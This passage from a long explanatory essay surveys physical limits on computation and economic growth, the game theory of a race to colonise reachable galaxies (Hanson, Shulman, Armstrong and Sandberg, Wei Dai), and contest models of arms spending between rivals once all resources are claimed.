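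Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Lloyd explains this minimum in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. The laws of physics never let two different states of a closed system turn into the same state, so the information in an erased bit must move elsewhere. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, it warms them. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the energy the world now uses is enough to erase at most about 7 × 10³³ bits a second. The minimum would be lower in a colder universe.

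Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can calculate without erasing anything. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can in principle consist entirely of reversible steps. But real computers make mistakes, and erasing a wrong bit dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy.

Energy also limits computing speed. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, regardless of its design. Lloyd calculates that a one-kilogram computer that converted all its mass into usable energy could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. If it filled one litre, it could store about 10³¹ bits, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, the computer would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts to correct the errors, slightly more than the Sun's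 output. Lloyd thinks a kilogram of ordinary matter might manage 10⁴⁰ operations a second. If a one-kilogram computer started at 10¹⁵ operations a second and doubled its speed every two years, it would reach 10⁴⁰ in about 170 years and Lloyd's absolute maximum in about 240.

A civilisation could gather more matter, but Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, derive a limit on how much it could ever collect. They assume that *dark energy*, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Matter beyond a certain distance then recedes faster than light and can never be collected. In their scheme, the civilisation sends out machines at nearly the speed of light to convert matter into radiation and beam it home.

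The round trip is possible only within half that distance, which encloses an eighth of the volume. The expansion of space also stretches the radiation on its way back, leaving an eighth of its energy. The civilisation therefore receives at most 1/64 of the total, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. The acceleration of the expansion also keeps empty space slightly above absolute zero, so processing a bit always takes a minimum amount of energy. Dividing the energy received by that minimum gives a maximum of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits over the whole future. Krauss and Starkman conclude that computing power cannot keep doubling every 18 months for more than 600 years. That would be 400 doublings, enough to go from a single bit to the maximum, so a civilisation that already has computers would reach the limit sooner.

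Dark energy may not be constant. In *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, Lahav and Shah (2026) put the evidence that it changes at 3.2 to 3.4 standard deviations, which is less than in earlier analyses and short of the five that physicists require for a discovery, and they judge the case "Not Proven". In the changing model they examine, gravity overcomes dark energy again in about six billion years and the universe's expansion slows. *Does DESI point towards transient cosmic acceleration?* (2026) proposes another model in which the acceleration may be temporary. If either model is right, Krauss and Starkman's bound does not hold, and a civilisation might go on acquiring resources forever. But it could not expand faster than light, so its growth rate from expansion would fall towards zero.

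### Can value grow without more resources?

Economists measure output by its value, and people may keep finding ways to get more value from the same energy and matter. According to the Energy Institute's figures, the world economy has grown 14-fold over the past 75 years while energy use has grown sixfold, so a unit of output now takes less than half as much energy.

The economist Noah Smith disputes Murphy's argument in a 2012 post that he later republished on his blog Noahpinion. He argues that virtual goods can keep improving while using little energy. Murphy had objected that some people would refuse to live in a virtual world, but Smith points out that the economy can grow even if a hundred such people gain nothing from that growth.

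Murphy replies in his 2022 article that efficiency also has limits. LED lamps are already within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum, and electric motors are 80 to 90% efficient. His main argument is about prices. If energy use and other physical production stopped growing when they made up half the economy, while total output kept growing by 2.3% a year, physical goods would be 5% of the economy a century later and 0.5% after another century. Food and energy would be almost free, although both are essential and in limited supply. Murphy thinks this is absurd, because one person could buy the entire supply and then raise the price. He concludes that the physical share must stop falling at some point. If it stops at 25%, the economy can only double after physical production stops growing, and then its growth ends too.

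Smith answered an earlier version of this argument with the example of air, which is finite, essential and free. Nobody corners the market in air, because its price would rise as they bought it. The comparison is weak, since there is more air than anyone can use, whereas people at the limit of their energy supply would probably want more.

Murphy's argument has a different gap, which is that a fixed share of spending on physical goods does not by itself stop growth. Suppose the people of a valley always spend half their income on grain and half on concerts. The harvest stays the same, but musicians learn to give twice as many concerts. The price of grain doubles relative to that of a concert, so grain still takes half of all spending, but people have twice as much music and no less food. By a standard measure, output has risen by about 41%. Growth can continue as long as people value the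 extra concerts. Murphy accepts that innovation and the quality of life can improve after physical growth ends, so his disagreement with Smith is partly about what to call "growth".

Karnofsky's follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, considers how much better life would have to become for growth to continue. He imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as a year of today's world output, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who has a full year of such seconds. Growth of 2% a year would reach this level in about 9,000 years. Karnofsky gives 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year. After another 1,200 years of growth, each person's year would have to be about 20 billion times better still.

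He concedes that this does not prove such growth impossible. A comment on *This can't go on* cites a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord that consciousness may have economies of scale, so that a digital mind with a million times the resources might be worth more than a million ordinary ones. That could make the limit much higher, but growth still would not be exponential. For instance, if value rose with the square of resources, expansion through space would make value grow at a rate of 6/t instead of 3/t.

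Unenumerated's *Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009) similarly suggests that there may be more room for growth than Hanson's count of atoms implies. Lloyd's computer stores about a million times as many bits as a kilogram of ordinary matter has atomic nuclei, but growth of 2% a year would use up that extra capacity in 700 years.

Lloyd's bounds also support a more general argument for a limit on value. A kilogram of matter in a litre has a finite number of distinguishable states and can pass through only a finite number of them in a year. So if someone's values stay the same, there is a maximum value they can get from using that kilogram for a year. That maximum is unknown, so the economists may be right that value can keep growing long after energy use stops growing. Smith expects growth to end for a reason closer to Keynes's than to Murphy's. He thinks people will eventually satisfy all their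 wants, most easily by changing those wants.

### Owners of a fixed output

A physical limit on growth provides a date to stop saving, which was missing from Trammell and Patel's advice to keep saving. Suppose nobody leaves the solar system, and A and B start with equal wealth in an economy that grows by 2.3% a year until it uses all the Sun's light, 1,330 years later. If A reinvests all its returns and B consumes a fifth of its own, B ends up with about 1/450 of A's wealth, even though B has 44 billion times what it started with. From then on, no sunlight is left for new solar collectors to catch, so both can consume everything beyond what they need to replace worn-out equipment without losing share to each other.

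A can still try to take what B has, and the end of growth may give A more reason for this contest spending. When new collectors earned 2.3% a year, A had no reason to spend money on a seizure that would return 1%. Once new collectors earn nothing, that seizure is the best investment available. Karnofsky expects people in a stagnant economy to be concerned with how to divide the resources they have.

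Vallstrom is more hopeful, because additional resources usually add less and less to well-being. People who already have plenty lose little by sharing and gain little by taking more, which may make cooperation easier and leave old civilisations with no reason to colonise whole galaxies. This may be true of A if it wants a good life, but it isn't true of a locust-like agent that values the billionth star as much as the first. B would have to spend resources on defences against such a neighbour.

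## The race for reachable galaxies and how it ends

A locust-like agent has little reason to attack its neighbours while it can still grow by settling unclaimed stars. Its rivals then face a race in which each star goes to whoever arrives first, and any resources they spend on art or happy lives could have gone into faster ships. Robin Hanson worked out how such a race would affect the people in it. Much of the argument since has been about how far the race could extend and how much of the resources at stake the competitors would use up along the way.

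### How a frontier selects for speed

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) pictures space as a desert with scattered *oases*, such as stars, that hold usable resources. A colony begins when a *seed* lands at an oasis. The colony turns the local resources into equipment, builds more seeds and launches them at oases further out. Dust and breakdowns destroy most seeds on the way. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so the first seed to land at one gets it.

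A lineage's average speed depends on how long each colony builds as well as on how fast its seeds fly. If seeds travel at half the speed of light, they take 40 years to cross 20 light-years, so a lineage whose colonies each build for 100 years before launching advances 20 light-years every 140 years. A rival whose colonies build for 90 years launches fewer seeds but covers the same distance every 130 years, and after 100,000 years it is about 1,100 light-years ahead.

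The rival can launch fewer seeds as long as one of them survives. If colonies at the front produced more than one surviving daughter colony on average, some lineage could give up the extra ones, launch earlier and pull ahead. Hanson concludes that at a stable leading edge, exactly one seed from each oasis survives on average, whether the colony launched ten or ten trillion.

Colonists at the front are also as patient as any saver in Ramsey's model. They will make an investment of any length if its returns let them keep up with the wave, but they invest only to keep racing. Those who fall behind try to catch up instead of settling down. Resources that take too long to exploit are useless in a race, so Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

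### Settlers who stay behind

Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson applied the model to humanity's descendants a million years from now. He gave his assumptions at least a 5% chance of fitting at least 5% of those descendants. Life at the front would be as hard as it is for most wild animals, with almost nothing left over for luxuries. But life behind the front could be very different, because a lineage can leave a few settlers at its oases without slowing much.

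If a colony's resources are still growing by 5% a year when it launches, it can leave 0.1% of them to settlers and make up the loss by waiting one more week. That delay slows the lineage by about one part in 7,000 if each step takes 140 years. The lineage slows even less if it leaves settlers only at oases so far behind the front that seeds from them hardly affect the race.

The settlers can then develop their oasis and spread to deserted ones nearby. Hanson assumes that conquering even a moderately developed oasis takes more resources than the oasis is worth, so whoever settles one first keeps it. Suppose two lineages each make up half of the front, and one leaves settlers at one oasis in ten while the other leaves them at one in a thousand. The first will hold about 99% of the oases where anybody stayed, even though the second travels slightly faster.

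Selection works against leaving settlers behind, but only weakly, so Hanson thinks that what fills the settled region may depend on almost arbitrary details of how the colonists make decisions. Settlers might spend their resources on what they value, but nothing in the model favours this over anything else they might do.

Even weak selection adds up over a long enough distance. A lineage that is slower by one part in 7,000 falls 10 light-years behind by the time the front has moved 70,000 light-years, a distance less than the width of the galaxy. To stay at the front for billions of light-years, it needs a way to preserve its values that slows it down less.

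### Shulman's Eudaimonians and Locusts

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term future, described such a way in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies and only then start creating happy lives.

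A Eudaimonian probe only has to carry extra instructions for this purpose. Any probe that can copy itself at its destination needs engines, fuel, a factory, protection against collisions, and an artificial intelligence with vast stores of data. Shulman guessed that the extra instructions would add perhaps one part in a billion to the data. They could be as brief as an order to obey later messages. Since the data might make up only a small part of the probe's mass, he estimated that the instructions would slow travel by about one part in a trillion.

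While the Locusts travel 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would then fall 0.01 light-years behind, a distance light crosses in less than four days. Collisions, exploding stars and uneven gaps between stars would cause much larger differences. If the Eudaimonians ended up with half the universe and nobody wasted any of it, the result could be half as good by their standards as having it all.

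Shulman accepted that the Eudaimonians would also burn resources for speed early in the race, if this gained them more than it used up. An early gain is valuable because each colony can found many others. As unclaimed galaxies run out, a new colony has fewer places to send its own probes, so extra speed gains less. The Eudaimonians would cut back well before the end and would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached.

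The argument fails if unclaimed space goes on forever. If the two civilisations start 10 light-years apart, the Locusts, with their advantage of one part in a trillion, close that gap after 10 trillion light-years. After a trillion trillion light-years, they are a trillion light-years ahead and can surround the Eudaimonians. Shulman's reply to Hanson therefore works only if the race is short compared with those distances.

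### Why the frontier closes

The expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies a ship can reach. Gravity holds galaxies together in groups, but the distances between groups grow. In the standard model of cosmology, this growth approaches a steady rate at which distances double every 12 billion years. A ship at constant speed then crosses a smaller and smaller fraction of the distance between groups in each doubling period.

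On a map that shows galaxies at their present distances, light would cover about 8.7 billion light-years during the first doubling, 4.3 billion during the second and 2.2 billion during the third. The total would never exceed 17.3 billion, however long the light travelled. The universe does not quite follow this pattern yet, and *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the actual limit at 16.5 billion light-years.

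About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. Three of them become unreachable every year. After about 150 billion years, nothing that leaves the Milky Way's group of 55 galaxies will be able to reach another group.

A ship travelling at a constant fraction of the speed of light can reach that same fraction of the distance that light can reach. At half the speed of light, a civilisation could reach only an eighth of the galaxies that light can reach. But a ship slower than another by one part in a trillion loses only three parts in a trillion of the volume, or less than a tenth of one galaxy. To make up a gap of 10 light-years with their tiny speed advantage, the Locusts would have to travel about 600 times as far as the edge of the reachable universe.

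Like Krauss and Starkman's bound on computation, this limit may not hold if dark energy weakens. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) fits a model in which it does weaken and finds a 93.8% probability, given the data and assumptions used, that the universe will eventually collapse. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) describes collapse as a remote possibility, and *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) reports that the acceleration continues for now. A collapse would also end the race, because ships could travel only until it happened, but it would leave the winners less time to enjoy what they had won. Shulman's argument may fail if the expansion continues forever without accelerating, because every galaxy would eventually come within reach.

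### Haste that the universe does not require

A civilisation without rivals would have little reason to hurry. By Ord's figures, waiting a million years before setting out loses 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a billion years loses about 20%. A year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the final result by even one part in 5 billion.

A rival changes this. If two groups start from the same place with equally fast ships, and one waits a million years, the other can reach every galaxy first. The delay barely reduces the total number of galaxies that can be reached, but the group that waits loses almost all of them to its rival.

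Even so, leaving at once is not always the best way to win. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, imagines two groups competing for a target 200 light-years away. The richer group has 80% of a solar system's resources, sets off immediately and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group would need 361 years if it did the same. But if it first gathers resources from nearby stars and uses them to build faster ships, it can arrive after 214 years. The richer group could copy this plan and win, so both have reason to invest before they race.

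### Launching probes at every galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate the energy needed to send probes from the solar system directly to every galaxy they could reach. They imagine a civilisation that has spent about 31 years taking Mercury apart and using the material to surround the Sun with solar collectors. Fixed launchers then fire the probes, which need rockets only to slow down on arrival. Each probe carries a *replicator*, a machine that can build copies of itself from local material. The table gives the time the collectors would need to power all the launches, for a 30-gram replicator and a 500-tonne one.

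| Rocket used to slow down | Speed (fraction of light's) | Galaxies in reach | Time with 30 g replicators | Time with 500 t replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

These galaxy counts are lower than Ord's, partly because they include only bright galaxies and partly because the expansion of space slows a coasting probe. Six hours of sunlight is about one part in seven trillion of the energy the Sun will give off over the next 5 billion years. If this design works, entering the race would take almost no energy compared with what the reachable galaxies could supply.

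It also weakens Hanson's argument that selection would favour waste. A wave that advanced 20 light-years at a time would need 5,000 generations of colonies to cross the galaxy, and in each generation the faster lineages could gain on the slower ones. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly straight to another galaxy and send copies to all its stars. As few as two steps then separate the most distant colony from its origin, which leaves very little time for selection.

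The disagreement is partly about dust. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably travel a million light-years in one voyage. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a civilisation launching probes at 99% of the speed of light would have to send about 31 to each of the most distant galaxies for one to arrive, and they allow 40 to be safe. But a probe's chance of survival falls exponentially with the amount of dust in its path. If dangerous dust were ten times denser than they assume, their formula would require about 700 trillion probes for each of those galaxies. They name dust as one of the weakest points in their design. If they have underestimated it, settlers may have to advance in shorter steps, as in Hanson's model.

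### Wei Dai's two-player race

A cheap launch does not guarantee a cheap race, because each side may spend more to outdo the other. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, illustrated this with a simple model. Two players each own half of Galaxy 1 and compete for Galaxy 2. They burn amounts c_A and c_B of their holdings on colonisation and divide Galaxy 2 in proportion to what they burned. Player A ends up with

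U = (0.5 − c_A) + c_A/(c_A + c_B)

When A burns a little more, it loses that much of Galaxy 1, and its share of Galaxy 2 grows at the rate c_B/(c_A + c_B)². A therefore stops when this rate falls to 1. The players are in the same position, so both burn the same amount c. The condition becomes 1/(4c) = 1, which gives c = 0.25. Each burns half of what it owns, gets half of Galaxy 2, and ends with 0.75. If each had burned the same token amount, both would have ended with almost 1.

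For a prize worth V instead of 1, each player burns V/4, as long as it owns that much. The players stop burning resources when no prize is left, as Shulman's argument requires. But by then the two players have burned half the value of every galaxy they competed for. With n equal players, the total burned rises to (n − 1)/n of each prize, which is 90% for ten players. So competition can end after using up most of what the winners might have enjoyed.

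The model also raises a difficulty for the idea that the Eudaimonians should copy their rivals. If player B is a Locust that wants only to get as much of Galaxy 2 as it can, it burns its whole half of Galaxy 1. A's best response is to burn only about 0.21, which leaves it with 0.29 of Galaxy 1 and wins it 0.29 of Galaxy 2, or 0.59 altogether. B then finishes with 0.71 and is richer at the start of the next contest. If A copied B instead, it would burn everything it owned at the start and end with 0.5. In Shulman's race, by contrast, copying the Locusts uses up almost nothing.

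Two players like those in Dai's original model would benefit from agreeing to burn almost nothing. But Dai expects some parties to get better terms by threatening to destroy resources, or to risk destroying them. A more cautious or altruistic party could not copy this strategy either, because its threats would not be credible.

### Whether spending more wins more territory

Some people who replied to Dai reject the model's assumption that a player can gain a larger part of the next galaxy by burning more resources. They think a tiny fraction of a civilisation's resources would be enough to send an enormous number of probes at nearly the highest possible speed, so burning the rest would gain it little. How far this is true depends on the energy needed to reach different speeds.

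| Speed (fraction of light's) | Energy per kg of probe, as a multiple of the energy in 1 kg of matter | Delay behind light over a million light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 1,000,000 years |
| 90% | 1.3 | 111,000 years |
| 99% | 6.1 | 10,100 years |
| 99.9% | 21 | 1,000 years |
| 99.99% | 70 | 100 years |

In the lower rows, each step takes a little over three times as much energy and removes nine tenths of the remaining delay. Gaining the last 900 years makes little difference to the size of a civilisation's territory, but it could decide who reaches a particular galaxy first. Sandberg finds that if two groups start together and know each other's plans, the richer one can take everything by sending slightly faster probes to all the same places. A poorer group of Eudaimonians would do worse in this case than in Dai's model, which gives each side at least a part in proportion to its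 spending.

But speed has a practical limit. Gas between the stars strikes a fast probe like a beam of radiation, and a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light. A long, thin probe could go faster before it overheated. Once both groups' probes travel at the limit, more energy gives neither group an advantage. Reaching high speeds also takes few resources on this scale. By Sandberg's figures, converting one solar system's mass into probes and energy would be enough to send thousands of tonnes of probes to every reachable star at 96% of the speed of light.

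The number of probes has no such limit. Sandberg notes that a group whose probes already travel at the speed limit may send extra ones in the hope of arriving first. He calls these extra probes "lottery tickets" and notes that very large numbers of them could in principle use up any amount of resources. Dai similarly answered his critics that a civilisation could send more colony ships, escorted by warships, instead of faster ones. He added that if probes cannot cross the whole universe in one flight, colonies along the way will keep finding new targets within range.

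How much the players burn depends on how strongly spending affects the division of Galaxy 2. If they divide it in proportion to c_A^k and c_B^k, where k measures the strength of that effect, each player burns k/4. Dai's original model is the case where k = 1.

| k | Part of Galaxy 2 won by a player that burns twice as much as its rival | Fraction of its holdings each player burns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
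| 0.1 | 52% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 0.5% |

Nobody knows the value of k for a race between galaxies. Because of the speed limit, k is probably low for spending on speed, at least once both sides can reach that limit. It could still be high for spending on more probes, particularly if many probes fail or if rival probes fight over a star.

One person who replied to Dai used to think Hanson was probably right about the waste, but now puts the chance at about 30%. They point out that Hanson never estimated what fraction of resources the race would destroy. It could be less than a millionth if the racers mostly used the starlight given off during the race. Ord notes that stars will turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their lifetimes, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. A civilisation that could use black holes this way would lose little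 by using up the starlight. But it could also burn a whole star quickly to launch more probes, which is why Dai thinks such technology makes the race more wasteful.

### Keeping the goal until the race is over

Even if the race leaves most resources intact, the Eudaimonians must still want happy lives when it ends. A civilisation expanding at the speed of light would reach half of the available galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion.

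Shulman argued that computers can preserve instructions far better than living things preserve their genes. If a probe keeps five copies and each has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at the same place between checks, the chance that a majority are wrong there is about one in 100,000 trillion. Otherwise, the probe can restore the damaged copies from the good ones. Selection would also barely favour probes that lost the instruction, since losing it would speed them up by only one part in a trillion.

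This protects the text of the instruction better than its meaning. An intelligent colony has to decide what counts as a rich and happy life in circumstances that nobody at home foresaw, and its successors may interpret the same words differently. Ord thinks a civilisation's values could drift so far over such periods that one might say new civilisations had replaced it. Fewer steps between home and the last colony mean fewer opportunities for drift during the journey, but values could still drift after arrival, since a colony may exist for billions of years.

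The plan also requires foresight. One of Shulman's readers objected that waiting until the right moment to consume takes a great deal of self-control, and another commenter replied that this is easier to program into a probe than to find in a human being. But a colony need not wait for the whole race to end. A colony deep inside settled territory can start to consume as soon as it has no chance of beating anyone to an unclaimed galaxy, even if probes elsewhere still have billions of years to travel. By then, its consumption doesn't reduce the territory the Eudaimonians can claim.

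This holds only if nobody can take the colony's own galaxy, which depends on how many resources defending it requires. Once the expansion of space has cut galaxy groups off from one another, no group can take anything from another, however much it has saved. Neighbours within the same group will still be able to reach each other.

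## Armed neighbours once everything is claimed

Suppose growth has ended and neighbours have divided everything among themselves, but can still reach one another, like settlers in one galaxy or countries on one planet. Anyone who wants more must take it from somebody else, so each has to decide how much to spend on weapons. How much they have left to enjoy depends on that decision.

### How much equal rivals spend on arms

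In 1988 the economist Jack Hirshleifer modelled how rivals divide their resources between arms and the production of goods. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) sets out the model for two rivals. Nobody's property is secure, so all the goods go into one pool, which the rivals divide according to their arms. If a rival puts a fraction d of its resources into arms, its share of the pool is proportional to d^m, where m measures how decisive superiority in arms is. A rival with twice as many arms as the other gets 67% of the pool if m is 1, and 54% if m is 0.25. The share can also stand for the chance of winning the whole pool in a war.

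Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, gives the payoff for any number of rivals. If n rivals have one unit of resources each, rival i ends up with

V_i = [d_i^m / (d_1^m + … + d_n^m)] × [(1 − d_1) + … + (1 − d_n)]

Suppose all of them put the same fraction d into arms, and one considers adding 1% to its arsenal. That raises its d^m by m%. Because its own arms already make up 1/n of the total, its portion of the pool rises by only m(n − 1)/n %. The pool, which holds n(1 − d), shrinks by d/(n(1 − d)) %. The rival stops adding arms when the gain equals the loss:

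m(n − 1)/n = d/(n(1 − d))

Solving for d gives

d = m(n − 1) / (1 + m(n − 1))

| Number of rivals | Spent on arms if m = 0.01 | If m = 0.25 | If m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 2% | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 8% | 69% | 90% |
| 100 | 50% | 96% | 99% |

Spending on arms doesn't change who gets what, since equal rivals end up with equal shares. In Wei Dai's race for a new galaxy, the players stopped burning resources once there was no prize left. Armed neighbours compete over what they produce, so they have to arm again each time they produce more.

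How much each rival spends on arms depends on how many rivals can reach one another. When m is 1, each of ten rivals spends nine tenths of its resources on arms if all ten can reach one another, but half if they live in five separate valleys, two to a valley.

### Rich rivals and patient rivals

Wealth an agent gathered during the years of growth is worth less if the agent then has to fight for it. Suppose two neighbours have 140 and 60 units, and m is 1. Each puts 50 into arms. They turn the remaining 100 units into goods and each gets half, so the richer neighbour goes from 140 to 50 and the poorer one only from 60 to 50. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. Being good at production doesn't help either. If two neighbours have equal resources but one is four times as productive, the less productive one puts twice as much into arms, because it gives up less output by doing so, and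 gets two thirds of the goods.

Larger differences in wealth do give the richer side an advantage. In the earlier example where A and B filled the solar system, A finished with about 450 times B's wealth. According to the model, B would spend everything on arms, A would buy about 20 times as many, and B would still get nearly 5% of the pool, about 20 times what it started with. The model probably overstates the weaker side's chances, since it assumes that an army outnumbered twenty to one wins one war in 21. Even so, A may not keep everything it gained by saving while B consumed.

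Patience can make war more likely. Rivals often prefer an armed peace because war is destructive and risky. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that a war, unlike a yearly settlement, can change the balance of power for a long time. Two equal neighbours might each have 100 units a year, spend half on arms and consume the other 50. Suppose a war would destroy ten years of harvests and leave the winner with 200 units a year and nobody to guard against. With even odds, each neighbour would give up 50 units a year for ten years in exchange for an average gain of 50 a year ever after. An agent that cares only about the average outcome should fight if its discount rate is below about 7%. The most patient savers, who came to own the economy under secure property, are therefore the most likely to start a war when property is insecure.

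Selection may also favour aggression. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) examines small sets of players, such as the countries of one region, where a player gets ahead by harming a rival as well as by helping itself. It finds that the preferences that survive in such groups lead players to reject some peaceful divisions they would accept in an ordinary equilibrium.

### The defender's edge

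So far a weapon has been worth the same in attack and defence. In practice a defender often has the advantage, because of a wall or a mountain pass, for example. Let λ be the defender's edge, so that with equal arms a defender with an edge of 9 keeps nine tenths of what it is guarding. For a prize of fixed value b, the lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* derive what each side spends when m is 1 and a unit of arms costs 1:

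spending = λb / (1 + λ)²

Evenly matched sides each spend a quarter of the prize. If the defender has a ninefold advantage, each side spends only 9%, because attackers who expect to fail spend less, and the defender can then spend less too.

The next table extends this formula to neighbours who both guard their own harvest and raid everyone else's. It gives each neighbour's total spending on arms as a fraction of its harvest.

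| Defender's edge | One neighbour | Nine neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 38% | 53% |
| 9 | 18% | 21% |
| 99 | 2% | 2% |

When defenders have a large advantage, a single armed neighbour is less of a burden, and the number of neighbours hardly matters, because nine raiders who all face poor odds are little more trouble than one.

A good court can protect property as a wall does. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) use the same kind of formula for lawsuits, where the advantage comes from the court's ability to tell a true claim from a false one. They argue that laws, capable governments and social norms all reduce the cost of conflict, but find that this cost is still far higher than economists' usual estimates of the output lost through taxes and trade barriers.

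In all these models somebody always arms, because against an unarmed neighbour a single weapon takes everything. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, considered this a serious flaw, since real victors get tired and never find everything their victims own. He proposed a formula in which success depends on the difference between the two arsenals instead of their ratio:

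chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(k × (rival's arms − own arms)))

Here k measures how effective weapons are. In Hirshleifer's example, the prize is worth 100 and k is 0.04. If neither side is armed, the first unit of arms raises the chance of winning by about one percentage point. That gain is worth 1, the same as the unit's cost, so neither side benefits from arming and the peace holds. If k doubles to 0.08, the first unit is worth twice its cost and the peace breaks down. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* analyses this model in full and likewise identifies better weapons as an important cause of conflict.

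Peace also fails if one side wants the prize much more than the other. When one rival values it at 400 and the other still values it at 100, the first spends 66 on arms, while the second spends nothing and accepts a 7% chance of winning it.

### What countries spend

Countries today partly resemble the rivals in the model, since they have claimed nearly all the land and no government stands above them. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026), the world's armed forces cost $2,887 billion in 2025, the highest sum it has recorded and 41% more than a decade earlier. Yet this was only 2.5% of world output, which left 97.5% for everything else.

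The arming formula gives a figure of 2.5% when m(n − 1) is only 0.026. Military spending varies widely between countries. Ukraine spent 3.7% of its output on its military in 2016 and 40% in 2025. In the formula, 40% corresponds to a single opponent and an m of two thirds. Russia spent 7.5% in 2025, Israel 7.8%, the United States 3.1% and Mexico 0.7%.

Low military spending today does not prove that a world without growth would be as peaceful. Countries can still get richer by investing rather than attacking anyone, and a conqueror can't easily seize an economy that depends on the skills and cooperation of its people. Alliances and nuclear weapons also discourage attacks. Fields and mines are easier to seize than a software industry, and solar collectors that run themselves may be too.

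Early modern Europe may be a better comparison, because economies grew slowly and land was the main form of wealth. Its monarchies commonly spent more than half their revenue on war and war debts, whereas governments now spend an average of 6.9% of their budgets on the military. But those monarchies collected much less of their countries' output in tax. A king who collected a tenth of output and spent 70% of that revenue on war used 7% of output, slightly less than the share Russia spent on its military in 2025. Plunder and forced quartering caused further losses that royal budgets did not record.

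The 2.5% also covers only part of contest spending, since it leaves out lawsuits, lobbying, locks and most police work.

### Whether one star could conquer another

Hanson assumed that conquering a settled oasis would rarely be worthwhile, but he thought that weapons able to destroy a colony from a great distance might be practical, and harder to defend against than an invasion. A small target can dodge something fired from light-years away by moving unpredictably, but a vast structure around a star may be too slow to do so. If the most productive structures are also the easiest to hit, their owners may have to build safer, less productive ones instead.

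In an article for Nautilus, the writer Phil Torres expects settled space to be violent. Torres argues that settlers on different worlds would evolve and re-engineer themselves into species that hardly understood one another. None could be sure that a neighbour's weapons were only for defence, so each would arm in response to the others even if all wanted peace. A common government would be too slow to keep order. A call for help from a planet 20 light-years away takes 20 years to arrive, and ships at a quarter of the speed of light need another 80 years to get there. Torres also doubts that the threat of retaliation would deter attacks, because a victim with a huge number of neighbours might never learn which one had attacked. A species that feared such an attack might decide to strike first.

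Milan Ćirković, an astronomer, replies in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that interstellar war is close to a contradiction in terms. An invader has to bring its whole force across light-years, while the defenders know their surroundings and can concentrate everything they have. If the defenders are losing, they can destroy whatever the invader came for, apart from the star itself. An invader would also have little reason to attack a defended star when so many undefended ones are available. Even if settlers held 99% of the Galaxy's 100 billion stars, a billion would remain.

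The last point depends on some territory remaining unclaimed. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* suggests that once every star in the Galaxy had an owner, raiders would do better to look in neighbouring galaxies, but those will fill up too. The threat to destroy the spoils deters attackers who want them, but not those who, as Torres fears, attack to remove a possible danger.

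Ćirković also dismisses weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Scattering the Milky Way's stars would take tens of millions of years and at least as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns would release. But an attacker doesn't need to scatter the stars if it can kill the people who live around them, which would take far less energy. His argument therefore doesn't answer Hanson's concern about long-range weapons that attackers would have the resources to use.

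Distance gives defenders some warning, but less if the weapon is faster. Light from a launch 20 light-years away takes 20 years to reach them. If the weapon travels at half the speed of light, they then have 20 years to prepare before it arrives. At 99% of the speed of light, they have about ten weeks.

### Rivals who want to disarm and rivals who do not

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse. The first is an ordinary arms race, in which every side would rather have a smaller arsenal and spend the savings on something else. The sides can solve this problem by making credible commitments, and he has some hope that better technology will make this easier. With two rivals and m = 1, an agreement to disarm doubles what each can consume.

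Such an agreement is hard to enforce without a higher authority. In the earlier game between two households, a neighbour could punish a broken promise by building a large house a year later. But a neighbour that has given up all its weapons may not survive long enough to punish anyone. Rivals are therefore more likely to keep a pact that leaves each of them enough weapons to survive a surprise attack, and they will continue to spend resources on those weapons.

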